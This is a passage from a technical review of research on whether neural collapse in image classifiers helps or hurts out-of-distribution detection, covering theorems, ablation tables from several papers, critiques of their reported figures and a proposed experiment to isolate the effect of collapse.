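Here $R$ is the length of the centred class means. With ten classes and $K=1$, $v$ is 0.09. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the variance lies between 0.065 and 0.135.

A second theorem says when an OOD input must have a lower variance than every familiar one. It uses centred features rescaled to length one, written $u$ here, and applies the same assumptions to them. The squared distance to a class mean is then

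$$\lVert u-\mu_c\rVert^2 = 1 + R^2 - 2\,u\cdot\mu_c$$

Only the last term differs between classes, so the variance is four times that of the inner products $u\cdot\mu_c$. These sum to zero because the centred class means do. A familiar input's inner product with its own class mean is at least $a = R(R-\epsilon)$. Its variance is smallest when the other classes share the remaining $-a$ equally, which gives $4a^2/(C-1)$. If all of an OOD input's inner products are smaller than $t$ in absolute value, its variance is less than $4t^2$. Its variance is therefore guaranteed to be lower if

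$$\max_c |u\cdot\mu_c| < \frac{R(R-\epsilon)}{\sqrt{C-1}}$$

Near full collapse, $R$ is close to 1 and $\epsilon$ is close to 0. The guarantee then holds only if the OOD feature's cosine with every class mean is below about 0.33 for ten classes, or about 0.03 for a thousand. It therefore excludes the hardest cases, OOD inputs whose features land near a class mean.

The same algebra connects MahaVar to NECO. For a simplex, the variance equals $4R^2\lVert Pu\rVert^2/(C-1)$, where $P$ projects onto the space that the class means span. $\lVert Pu\rVert$ is the NECO score of a centred feature, so both detectors mainly measure how much of a feature lies in that space. A feature halfway between two class means, rescaled to the same norm as a class mean, lies entirely in that space and gives the same variance as a class mean. The variance therefore has to be combined with the nearest-class distance.

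Experiments on three ImageNet networks support this. The variance alone had an average AUROC of only 59.9%, but adding it to the Mahalanobis score on length-one features raised AUROC from 87.8% to 88.6% and lowered FPR95 from 47.4% to 44.7%. The tested detector uses Mahalanobis distances and doesn't centre the features, so its link to NECO is only approximate. Kim and Yoon also tuned the weight of its variance term on OOD validation images.

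A simplex for 1,000 classes needs at least 999 dimensions. The variance term raised AUROC by about 1.2 points on the two networks with more than 1,000 features, but by only 0.3 on a ViT with 768 features. This fits the theory, although three networks are too few to rule out other explanations.

### A network that keeps only the class

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe a construction that shows how collapse could ruin detection. It replaces a trained classifier's features with a code for the predicted class, with a 1 in that class's position and zeros elsewhere. The classifier's accuracy stays the same, but every input maps to one of $C$ points. A house number that the network labels "lorry" would have the same features as a correctly labelled lorry, so no detector that uses only those features could tell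 them apart.

Ordinary training doesn't go this far, but it may discard information that doesn't help classification. Yang, Kar and colleagues argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) that this happens when all training images come from one domain, such as microscope images of colon tissue. Knowing that an image shows tissue doesn't help a classifier distinguish tissue types, but it would help a detector reject a picture of a house number.

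Their theorem divides the input into domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$, which it assumes to be independent. It describes training as the minimization of

$$L = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

Here $z$ is the network's representation and $y$ the label. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term penalizes keeping information about the input, and the second rewards information about the label. Within one domain, $x_d$ carries no information about the label, so keeping it raises the first term without improving the second. The best representation that keeps everything relevant to the label therefore has $I(x_d;z)=0$.

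The theorem is weaker than it sounds. Networks train on cross-entropy, which has no explicit penalty for keeping information, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice. Mutual information also depends on the distribution of inputs. If $x_d$ is the same for every training image, $I(x_d;z)$ is zero for any network, even one whose features would change greatly for an image from a new domain.

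For the experiments, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each of 11 single-domain datasets with a third of the classes held out. They tested it on the held-out classes and on images from other domains, such as handwritten digits and house numbers. They also used DINOv2, an image network trained without labels on very varied images, whose weights they left unchanged. These are the average FPR95 values over ten of the datasets:

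| Detector | Held-out classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Nearest neighbour on DINOv2 features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbour | 64.3% | 2.5% |

On satellite images, the softmax score accepted 41.3% of images from held-out classes but 49.8% of images from other domains, which should have been easier to reject. For the colon network, the softmax score accepted an average of 53.0% of images across eight datasets from other domains. The abstract gives 53.0% as the figure for handwritten digits, but the detailed results list 38.2% for digits.

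The filter rejects images that lie far from the training images in DINOv2's feature space, then passes the rest to an ordinary detector. Its success shows that DINOv2 keeps domain information, but not that the fine-tuned network lost it. On the colon network, the Mahalanobis score cut the average FPR95 for other domains from 53.0% to 12.5%, so the network's features still held much of that information, even though the softmax score didn't reflect it.

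### Does a narrow feature space hide unfamiliar inputs?

The theorem about domain features doesn't measure the geometry of a trained network. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, did so for eight single-domain datasets, using the effective rank:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the features' variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If the variance is spread equally over five directions, the effective rank is 5. On six of eight datasets, a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features had an effective rank of only 0.86 to 1.15 times the number of training classes. On the other two, photographs of rocks and of rubbish, the ratios were about 62 and 13, respectively.

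The paper offers a theorem to explain why distance scores fail in such a narrow space. It concerns the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the average amount by which one would have to move the scores in one group to match those in the other. For the nearest-neighbour score, the bound is at most

$$W_1(S_{\text{ID}}, S_{\text{OOD}}) \le \delta + 4\tau^2$$

$\delta$ is the remaining difference between ID and OOD features inside the class subspace, and $\tau^2$ bounds the average squared length of their components outside it. If both are small, ID and OOD inputs get similar scores.

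But similar scores can still be perfectly separable. Suppose every familiar feature lies exactly on its class mean, and every OOD feature lies 0.1 away from a class mean, in a direction outside the class subspace. The nearest-neighbour distance is then 0 for all familiar inputs and 0.1 for all OOD inputs. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.1, yet AUROC is 1.

The example also violates the theorem. With $\delta = 0$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the bound is 0.04, but the true distance is 0.1. The main text bounds squared distances but applies the result to unsquared ones. The first step of the appendix's proof has a term proportional to $\tau$, which would avoid the error.

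The paper's measurements suggest that OOD inputs keep some displacement outside the class subspace. On average, OOD features had more energy there than familiar ones in 28 of 30 tests on the six narrow datasets and in all ten tests on the other two. NECO relies on this pattern.

Detection did not consistently get worse as rank fell. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, the Mahalanobis score accepted 44.2% of images from other domains for the rock network, whose features were the least compressed. The food photograph and kidney tissue datasets both had low effective rank, but the score accepted 52.1% for food and only 3.8% for kidney tissue. The rock dataset has only about 1,550 training images, which may explain its poor result, so this comparison can't establish whether lower rank helps or harms detection.

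Yang and colleagues also trained networks to retain more information. They removed the differences between class means from DINOv2's features and trained the ResNet-50 to predict the remainder as it learned to classify. The ResNet-50's effective rank rose in 39 of 40 tests. Its average error rate on other domains fell from 25.6% to 13.9% with the Mahalanobis score and from 51.3% to 42.2% with the softmax score. This error rate is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs, which reverses the usual definition of FPR95.

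The improvement shows that better features help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of collapse, because the extra training also passes on knowledge from the much more varied images DINOv2 was trained on. Experiments that directly change the degree of collapse are better suited to measuring that effect.

### Displacement relative to spread

A simple illustration, with made-up numbers, shows why collapse can help in one case and harm in another. Take the earlier example of one feature and two classes with means at +2 and −2, and let $s$ be the standard deviation within each class. Consider the class at +2. OOD inputs that the network assigns to it have the same standard deviation, but their mean is lower by $d$. A detector that treats a higher value as more familiar then has

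$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

This is the same formula as for Glow's scores, with the displacement measured in units of $s$.

| Spread $s$ | Displacement $d$ | NC1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.005 | Nearly 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.57 |

The first row is the network before collapse. If collapse shrinks the classes and leaves the OOD inputs where they are, detection becomes almost perfect. If it shrinks the displacement of the OOD inputs by the same factor as the spread of the classes, AUROC doesn't change. If it shrinks the displacement more than the spread, detection gets worse. NC1 is 0.005 in all three collapsed cases because it is computed only from the ID data.

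The spread of the OOD features matters too. Suppose they are centred on the class mean but keep a standard deviation of 1 while the class shrinks to 0.2. The detector above would be at chance, but a detector based on distance from the class mean would have an AUROC of 0.87. If the spreads were equal, the distance-based detector would also be at chance. The effect of collapse can therefore depend on the detector as well as on the OOD data.

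### Collapse on training images and on new ones

Detection depends on how spread out new inputs from familiar classes are, but NC1 is usually computed on training images. Hui and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed on its training images but not on test images. They define two versions of collapse on test data. In the weak version, every new input lands on some class mean, while in the strong version it lands on the mean of its most probable class. The strong version is unrealistic because it would give the best possible classifier even after training on ten examples. Their class-code network shows that the weak version is possible, but it didn't occur in their experiments.

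They also found that larger training sets brought test features closer to collapse but left training features less collapsed. A lower NC1 on training data therefore doesn't guarantee tighter classes on new data. Collapse can even appear without useful learning. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites experiments in which it emerged in networks trained on random labels.

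A distance threshold set on training features can reject new familiar inputs if their features are more spread out. Suppose features have a standard deviation around their class mean of 0.2 for training inputs and 0.5 for new familiar inputs. A threshold that accepts 95% of the training features lies 0.39 from the mean, and only 57% of the new familiar inputs fall within that distance. The detector would flag the other 43% as OOD.

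Moving the threshold restores the acceptance rate but not the separation between ID and OOD inputs. If the new OOD inputs also have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a displacement of 1, the one-sided detector's AUROC is 0.92, whereas the training spread would suggest a value near 1. Because the Mahalanobis score estimates its covariance matrix from training features, it may also give too much weight to ordinary variation among new images if those features have collapsed more in some directions than in others. A user can check for both problems without OOD data by measuring distances on held-out ID images and using those distances to set the threshold.

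## What happens to detection when the degree of collapse is varied on purpose?

Researchers can't tell from the geometry alone whether stronger collapse helps OOD detection, so they have trained networks to collapse more or less than usual and compared the results. Two groups link stronger collapse to better detection, but another study found slightly worse detection after adding a loss that pulls each class's features closer together. Each of these interventions also changed something other than collapse. In the most detailed results, two networks with nearly the same NC1 differ by 22 points in FPR95.

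### Features of equal length

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, changed one step of an ordinary ResNet. They divided each feature vector by its length before passing it to the head:

$$z = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert_2}, \qquad f(x) = Wz + b$$

This is L2 normalization. The nearest-neighbour score rescales features the same way, but only after training. Here the rescaling is part of the network, so it affects what the network learns.

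An ordinary network can lower its cross-entropy loss by making its features longer. Suppose a feature has length 10 and lies at 30 degrees to its class's row of weights, which has length 1. Leaving out the constant $b$, the correct logit is 8.7, and doubling the feature's length doubles it to 17.3. Normalization sets the feature's length to 1, so the logit is 0.87. Turning the feature towards the weights can raise the logit to 1, but lengthening the feature before normalization has no effect. The network can still enlarge the weights, but it gets the full reduction in loss only if it also aligns the features of each class. Features that all have length 1 and point in the same direction are at the same point, which is variability collapse. Haas and colleagues found that collapse appeared earlier in training with normalization.

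Their detector came from Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), an earlier method that fits one Gaussian to the training features of each class and scores a new input by its density:

$$s_{\text{DDU}}(x) = \log \sum_c \pi_c \, \mathcal{N}\big(h(x);\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c\big)$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of training examples in class $c$. The Mahalanobis score uses one covariance matrix for all classes, whereas this detector estimates a separate $\Sigma_c$ for each. DDU also constrains the network during training so that distances between features roughly follow distances between inputs:

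$$a\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; b\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The lower limit keeps different inputs from ending up with the same features. Haas and colleagues suggest that the simplex structure of collapsed classes works well with this constraint. But complete collapse would violate it, because two different photographs of lorries would have identical features. In practice, collapse and the constraint were compatible, and adding L2 normalization to DDU's constraints improved detection in tests on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data and 15 random seeds per setting.

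Normalization also made short training runs competitive. The DDU baseline was trained for 350 epochs. Haas and colleagues report that a normalized ResNet-18 exceeded the baseline's mean AUROC after only 60 epochs, though its accuracy was 0.8 percentage points lower. A normalized ResNet-50 was more accurate than the baseline after 100 epochs, but its mean AUROC was one point lower. Normalization substantially improved the worst result among the seeds, which matters to a user who trains only one network. However, these runs differed from the baseline in both normalization and training length. Long training can itself harm detection, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from normalization.

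Stronger collapse isn't the only possible reason for the benefit either. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, point out that normalization frees the length of the features from the constraints of collapse. The gradient of the loss $\ell$ shows why:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = \frac{1}{\lVert h\rVert}\left(I - zz^\top\right)\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}$$

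The matrix in brackets removes the part of the gradient that lies along the feature, so the loss never directly pushes a feature to lengthen or shorten. Feature lengths before normalization can therefore differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, however tightly the normalized features cluster by class. A detector that uses those lengths could improve even if collapse contributed nothing. The later paper also makes a more modest claim about performance, that normalization gives capable detection for some models and datasets but doesn't set a new record.

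### Training on collapse directly

To study collapse without normalization, Haas and colleagues trained 15 ordinary ResNet-18 networks for 350 epochs and found that collapse and AUROC were correlated during training. They add that too much collapse can slightly reduce performance.

A correlation during training is weak evidence of a cause. Collapse, accuracy and the size of the logits all increase as the model trains, so each would correlate with an AUROC that rises for most of the run, even if collapse had no effect on AUROC.

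Haas and colleagues therefore also intervened by continuing to train the 15 networks from epoch 50 in two ways. The control group kept the cross-entropy loss, while the other group switched to a loss that optimizes collapse directly. Both groups started from the same point, so they did not differ in initialization or early training.

The printed gains of 0.38 and 0.008 do not match the printed ratio of 4.75, because 0.38 divided by 0.008 is 47.5. The likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point, since a gain of 0.038 would make the ratio exactly 4.75. That would also be a modest gain of 3.8 AUROC points rather than an implausible 38.

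This experiment provides stronger evidence than a correlation, but the group with the collapse loss also stopped training on cross-entropy. That might improve detection by itself, because Zhu and colleagues found that networks become more confident on OOD images late in ordinary training. A third group that kept cross-entropy and added the collapse loss would help separate the effect of collapse from the effect of stopping cross-entropy.

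### Two degrees of collapse in one network

Harun and colleagues tried to weaken collapse in one part of a network and strengthen it in another, so that the network could detect unfamiliar classes and also provide features from which a new classifier can learn them. They argue that the two goals need different degrees of collapse, because features that have shrunk to one point per class retain little information for telling new classes apart.

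Their network has three parts. The encoder produces the features for learning new classes, a projector of two further layers transforms those features, and the head computes the logits from the projector's output. Most of their experiments used VGG17, an image network without the shortcut connections of a ResNet, as the encoder.

An entropy regularizer weakens collapse in the encoder. The entropy of a continuous distribution measures how spread out it is, and it falls towards minus infinity as the features of each class shrink to a point. Harun and colleagues estimate the entropy from the distance between each feature and its nearest neighbour in the same batch. Leaving out constants, they add this term to the classification loss, multiplied by 0.05:

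$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \min_{i\neq n} \lVert \bar z_n - \bar z_i\rVert_2$$

Here $\bar z_n$ is the encoder's feature for image $n$, rescaled to length one, and $N$ is the batch size. Halving the distance to a nearest neighbour raises that image's term by 0.69, whether the distance drops from 0.2 to 0.1 or from 0.002 to 0.001. The penalty therefore grows without limit as two features approach each other. The penalty doesn't use labels, but with 512 images and a hundred classes, a batch contains about five images per class. As a class tightens, its images become each other's nearest neighbours, and the regularizer pushes them apart.

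The projector is meant to strengthen collapse. Harun and colleagues set its weights to a simplex ETF and froze them, so only the encoder and the head learn. For a layer of width $D$, the matrix is

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{D}{D-1}}\left(I - \frac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Multiplying a vector by $M$ subtracts the average of its coordinates from each coordinate and then rescales the result. For example, (6, 2, 1) has an average of 3 and becomes (3, −1, −2) times 1.22. This doesn't pull the images of a class together. The simplex here also has one vector per feature dimension, whereas the simplex of neural collapse has one per class. The actual projector goes from 512 features to 2,048 and back, so its matrices can't be exactly square, but the same doubt applies. Any collapse at its output has to come mainly from what the encoder learns.

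They also applied L2 normalization to the projector's output and used group normalization in the encoder. Group normalization rescales activations using averages from a single image, while batch normalization, the usual choice, uses averages over a batch of images.

### What they measured

Harun and colleagues trained the networks for 100 epochs on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. They measured FPR95 with the energy score on eight OOD datasets, including flowers, birds, aircraft and the small images of CIFAR-100. Some of the OOD images belong to training classes. The Oxford Pets dataset, for example, includes boxers and Chihuahuas, which are also ImageNet-100 classes, so part of the error on that dataset is unavoidable.

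The first experiment compared layers within a VGG17. Layers that were more collapsed, meaning they had lower NC1, were better at detecting OOD data, with a correlation of 0.77 between NC1 and detection error over four OOD datasets. Layers that were less collapsed were better for learning new classes, with a correlation of −0.60 between NC1 and the error on that task.

The correlation doesn't show how large the effect is, because Harun and colleagues first rescaled the errors for each OOD dataset so that the best layer scored 0 and the worst scored 1. Errors of 98%, 98.5% and 99% would become 0, 0.5 and 1, and so would errors of 40%, 65% and 90%. Depth is also a confound, because the features in later layers are more collapsed but have also been processed more and separate the training classes better. The energy score needs logits, so each layer also needs its own classifier, and a poor classifier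 could make a good layer look bad.

In a comparison of complete networks, the full method lowered VGG17's NC1 from 0.766 to 0.393 and its FPR95 from 94.9% to 65.1%. For ResNet-18, NC1 fell from 1.11 to 0.341 and FPR95 from 97.4% to 69.7%. In-distribution error rose by less than one percentage point for both networks.

These are large improvements on a very weak baseline. A detector that assigned scores at random would accept 95% of OOD inputs at this threshold, so the energy score detected almost nothing on the ordinary VGG17. ImageNet-100 is a harder test than CIFAR-10, but a result at chance level suggests that something about these networks did not suit the energy score. Fixing that problem could have greatly improved detection without collapse being the reason.

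### Where the pattern breaks

The full method combines at least the regularizer, the frozen projector and L2 normalization. Harun and colleagues also trained versions of the VGG17 with one component removed or altered. The table gives NC1 for the layer just before the head. NC4 here is the length of the logit vector the network would assign to an input whose features equal the global mean, $\lVert b + W\mu_G\rVert$, which should approach zero under collapse.

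| VGG17 network | NC1 | NC4 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without a projector | 0.766 | 37.5 | 94.9% |
| Full method | 0.393 | 0.32 | 65.1% |
| No entropy regularizer | 0.260 | 0.88 | 67.5% |
| Twice the weight on the regularizer | 0.428 | 0.32 | 65.9% |
| Projector learned instead of frozen | 0.498 | 1.42 | 74.0% |
| No L2 normalization | 0.579 | 1.34 | 68.9% |
| Batch normalization in the encoder | 0.372 | 0.54 | 69.5% |
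| Projector with one layer | 0.375 | 1.16 | 87.4% |
| Wider projector | 0.320 | 0.49 | 69.7% |
| Head frozen as a simplex ETF | 0.088 | 0.38 | 69.5% |
| Squared-error loss | 0.469 | 0.38 | 71.8% |

Some rows fit the claim that stronger collapse improves detection. Learning the projector instead of freezing it weakened collapse and raised FPR95 by 9 points. Removing L2 normalization also weakened collapse and raised FPR95 by 4 points.

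But five versions were more collapsed than the full method, and all five detected worse. The network with the frozen head had by far the lowest NC1, at 0.088, but its FPR95 was more than 4 points higher than the full method's. The wider projector had an NC1 of 0.320 and an FPR95 almost 5 points higher. The clearest exception is the one-layer projector. Its NC1 of 0.375 was close to the full method's 0.393, but it accepted 22 points more of the OOD images. The encoder's features in that network were much less collapsed, with an NC1 of 1.673, but detected slightly better, with an FPR95 of 86.6%.

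Across the ten networks with a projector, the correlation between NC1 and FPR95 is 0.07, or 0.19 without the one-layer version. With ten networks, it would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Harun and colleagues chose these networks to test components of their method, so they aren't a random sample. Even so, the correlation of 0.77 across layers doesn't hold between networks, which is the comparison a user would need to choose among them.

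The small vision transformer, ViT-T, is another exception. With the full method, its collapse weakened (NC1 rose from 2.467 to 2.748), but its detection improved (FPR95 fell from 90.2% to 83.2%). More than half of the average gain came from CIFAR-100, where FPR95 fell by 31 points. Detection got slightly worse on aircraft, pets and STL-10, a dataset of ten everyday classes.

The other averages also combine very different results across OOD datasets. Compared with a learned head, the frozen head lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 48.2% to 26.5% but raised it on flowers from 42.4% to 73.0%. If the much stronger collapse caused both changes, its effect depended on the OOD dataset. L2 normalization lowered the average by 3.8 points, and about two thirds of that came from flowers. Harun and colleagues do not report how much results varied between repeated runs, so the differences of 2 to 5 points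 in the table could partly be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 22-point difference for the one-layer projector.

### Depth, normalization and the choice of detector

The one-layer projector suggests that depth itself matters. A second frozen layer adds no learnable weights, but it comes after a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The ReLU could suppress weak activations from unfamiliar images and so lower their energy scores. NC1 wouldn't necessarily reflect this, because it describes only the training images.

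Normalization is a confound because it affects both collapse and the size of the features. *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse* (2026) proves a limit on how collapsed a nearly optimal network must be. The limit depends on the training loss, the weight decay and whether the last layer uses batch normalization. Its experiments found stronger collapse with batch normalization. Harun and colleagues found the same, with an encoder NC1 of 1.401 for batch normalization and 2.175 for group normalization. But their batch-normalized network, though more collapsed, had an FPR95 4 points worse. Three quarters of that gap came from CIFAR-100, so the way a normalization layer handles upscaled images may matter more here than collapse.

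A further complication is that these experiments use the energy score as their only detector. Adding a constant to every logit shifts the score but does not change the cross-entropy loss, so training does little to stop this offset from varying between inputs. That variation could obscure the difference in scores between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs.

The NC4 column is consistent with such a problem. NC1 fell by half between the ordinary VGG17 and the full method, while NC4 fell by a factor of almost 120. If the logits at the global mean are mostly a shared offset, features that extend further along the direction of that mean will have a larger offset. Normalizing the features would then make the offset vary less, which would improve the energy score whether or not the classes are tighter.

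This explanation is uncertain. Across the ten networks with a projector, NC4 correlates with FPR95 at about 0.5, which is stronger than NC1's correlation but could still be due to chance. NC4 also can't explain the vision transformer's result, because it rose slightly as detection improved. Comparing the energy score with the maximum softmax probability on the same networks would test the explanation, since adding the same offset to every logit doesn't change the softmax. A detector that uses the features would also show whether the features had become easier to separate or only the logits had.

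### A loss that pulls features towards their class centres

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reached the opposite conclusion about tighter classes. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, which penalizes the squared distance between each feature and a learned centre for its class:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i \lVert z_i - c_{y_i}\rVert_2^2$$

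$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $z_i$ is the feature of image $i$, $c_{y_i}$ is the centre of its class, and $\alpha$ was 0.01. Ray combined features from an early and a late layer, rescaled them to length one and computed Mahalanobis distances. A small network then combined the distance, the largest cosine similarity to a class mean and the entropy of the softmax probabilities into the final score.

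Removing CenterLoss improved AUROC on all three OOD datasets:

| OOD data | With CenterLoss | Without CenterLoss | With CenterLoss, five seeds (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.9163 | 0.9372 | 0.9233 ± 0.0134 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes | 0.8955 | 0.9079 | 0.8930 ± 0.0039 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.9980 | 1.0000 | 0.9848 ± 0.0213 |
| Average | 0.9366 | 0.9483 | 0.9337 ± 0.0085 |

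The first two columns of results come from one random seed. Ray repeated only the version with CenterLoss on five seeds, and its average AUROC ranged from 0.9209 to 0.9448. The single result without CenterLoss is 1.7 standard deviations above the five-seed mean and just above the best seed, a difference that could easily be luck. The CIFAR-100 result is more convincing, at 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, but it still comes from one network, and the version without CenterLoss may vary more between seeds.

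The detector also saw OOD data before the test. Ray trained the small network that produces the final score on familiar images plus 5,000 SVHN images and 2,000 images of noise. He tested on different SVHN images, but the detector had already seen examples from two of the three OOD datasets. Only CIFAR-100 represents the case where a user doesn't know what OOD data to expect.

The SVHN images may have made little difference. Ray writes that leaving them out lowered the AUROC on SVHN from 0.9163 to 0.8914, but in his table it rose slightly, to 0.9222, and 0.8914 is the value for CIFAR-100. The average also rose, from 0.9366 to 0.9377, although Ray calls this a decline. This comparison used one seed and included CenterLoss, so it doesn't show how the SVHN images affected the version without CenterLoss.

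CenterLoss is also an imprecise way to vary collapse. Shrinking all features and centres to a tenth of their size reduces the penalty by a factor of 100 but leaves NC1 unchanged. Ray reports that the classes became more compact, with the compactness ratio rising from 2.5 to 7.5, but he gives no NC1 values. The networks trained for at most 40 epochs, with early stopping, and reached about 93% accuracy on test images. They may not have entered the terminal phase.

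Ray's explanation is that overly tight classes leave too little room between them and distort the covariance matrix. His theorem considers an OOD feature halfway between two class means that are a distance $\Delta$ apart. If the classes have almost no variance of their own, the covariance matrix is close to the small constant $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ that he adds to its diagonal, and the squared Mahalanobis distance is

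$$d = \frac{(\Delta/2)^2}{\epsilon}$$

He argues that $d$ can be as small as it is for familiar inputs if $\Delta$ is small. With his settings, the classes would have to almost coincide. The average squared distance of training features from their own class mean can't exceed the number of features, 512. For $d$ to be that low, $\Delta$ would have to be at most 0.14, whereas two features of length one at a right angle are 1.41 apart. CenterLoss pulls features towards the centre of their own class but has no term that pulls different classes together. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the result, though uneven shrinkage could still distort the covariance matrix.

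Despite these limits, Ray's result is a counterexample worth testing further. It comes from a detector based mainly on distances, while Harun and colleagues used only the energy score, so both results could be right.

### An experiment that would isolate NC1

To measure the effect of NC1 itself, an experiment would have to change it while keeping the architecture, the training data and the amount of training the same. Researchers could start as Haas and colleagues did, by training several networks with cross-entropy and copying each one before the terminal phase. Every copy would then continue with cross-entropy, the same learning-rate schedule and the same order of images. The copies would differ only in a target $\tau$ for NC1:

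$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\left(\log \text{NC1} - \log \tau\right)^2$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added term, which tightens the classes when NC1 is above its target and loosens them when NC1 is below it. Unlike with CenterLoss, the network can't meet the target by shrinking all its features. One copy of each network should have a target that follows the NC1 of ordinary training, which would show whether the added term affects detection even when it doesn't change collapse.

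The term might change other properties along with NC1, so researchers would have to measure accuracy, feature length, the angles between class means and the alignment of the head, and compare copies in which these are similar. They should also compute NC1 on held-out images, because a lower target might reduce NC1 only on the training images.

Changing collapse in other ways could help check whether collapse itself affects detection. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) reports that the two most popular ways of training classifiers almost never reach full collapse, and proposes training that places class prototypes on a sphere to get closer to it. Weight decay also changes the strength of collapse. If such different methods had the same effect on detection at the same NC1, that effect would be less likely to come from the side effects of any one method.

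The test should include the maximum softmax probability, the energy score, the Mahalanobis score and the nearest-neighbour score, on both near and far OOD data, with no OOD images used for tuning. If tighter classes improve the Mahalanobis score but not the energy score, for example, the effect depends on the detector. Ray found a standard deviation of 0.85 AUROC points between seeds. With that much variation, detecting a difference of one point with 80% probability would take about 12 independent networks per target. Copies that share a starting point probably vary together, which could reduce that number.

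## Can longer training hurt detection if stronger collapse helps it?

Zhu et al., Cheng et al. and Tajwar et al. all found that detection got worse late in training. This seems to conflict with the idea that stronger neural collapse improves detection, because longer training usually strengthens collapse.

Both sets of findings could hold if the decline begins before the terminal phase, or if the studies differ in their detectors, comparisons or OOD data. There is direct evidence that the decline can begin before training error reaches zero, and some of the evidence for collapse comes from comparing layers instead of epochs. Neither fact accounts for all the results. Differences in detectors and OOD data could also explain the conflict, but no experiment discussed here shows that they caused it. Accuracy doesn't explain it, because two ResNet-50 networks with nearly equal accuracy can differ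 by 11 AUROC points in OOD detection.

### Collapse is not the only thing that changes

The findings would contradict each other only if longer training affected detection through collapse alone. Let $A$ be a detector's AUROC, $c$ the strength of collapse and $m$ another property that changes during training, such as the network's confidence on OOD inputs. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{\partial A}{\partial c}\frac{dc}{dt} + \frac{\partial A}{\partial m}\frac{dm}{dt}$$

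Suppose that over the last forty epochs, tighter classes raise AUROC by 2 points while rising confidence on OOD inputs lowers it by 5. A study that followed the run would show a 3-point drop, even though an experiment that changed only collapse would show a gain.

The correlation that Haas and colleagues found between collapse and AUROC during training is also compatible with a late decline in detection. Suppose collapse strengthens in equal steps over six checkpoints while AUROC goes 0.80, 0.88, 0.92, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92. The correlation is still 0.79, because the early improvement is much larger than the decline after the fourth checkpoint.

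### Does the decline begin before the terminal phase?

In Zhu and colleagues' DenseNet-101 run, detection was best at about epoch 60, when the network still misclassified some training images. Cheng and colleagues found that AUROC began to fall as the training error approached zero. In both cases, the decline started before the terminal phase.

But timing resolves the conflict only if detection also stops getting worse once the terminal phase begins, and perhaps recovers as collapse strengthens. The evidence for that is much weaker. Cheng and colleagues saw sharp swings late in their 200-epoch runs but no clear recovery. The drop that Tajwar and colleagues reported came in runs longer than 200 epochs. If their networks had fitted nearly all the training images by then, as is likely on CIFAR-10, the further decline happened in the terminal phase.

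Test error can follow a similar course. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) describes runs in which it falls, rises and then falls again. Stopping training at the first rise would miss the second fall. If detection behaved this way, a short run could end while detection was getting worse and a longer one while it was recovering.

*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports this pattern for convolutional networks trained for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. It appeared only in networks wide enough to fit the training data. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021) suggests that fitting noise may cause the pattern. Its method updates the training targets as the network learns, and test error fell steadily once those updates began after epoch 40. This explanation resembles the memorization account of the decline in detection.

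These experiments measured test error, so they don't show that detection recovers. In the runs of Zhu and colleagues, test loss kept falling while detection got worse, without the temporary rise seen in double descent. Detection would therefore have to go through double descent separately from test loss. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) cautions that double descent is not expected under common practices such as early stopping, though it mainly discusses double descent as the number of parameters grows, not the number of epochs.

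### Do the two groups use different detectors?

Zhu and colleagues tracked the energy score and ODIN, which use the logits, while Haas and colleagues used the density of the features. Late training could make the logits of familiar and unfamiliar inputs more alike while leaving their features easy to separate.

But the type of detector doesn't fully explain the differences between the studies. Harun and colleagues linked stronger collapse to better detection with the energy score, while Ray found slightly worse detection with a detector based mainly on feature distances. The energy-score results are a more serious exception than Ray's, which is weak because it rests on a single network without CenterLoss.

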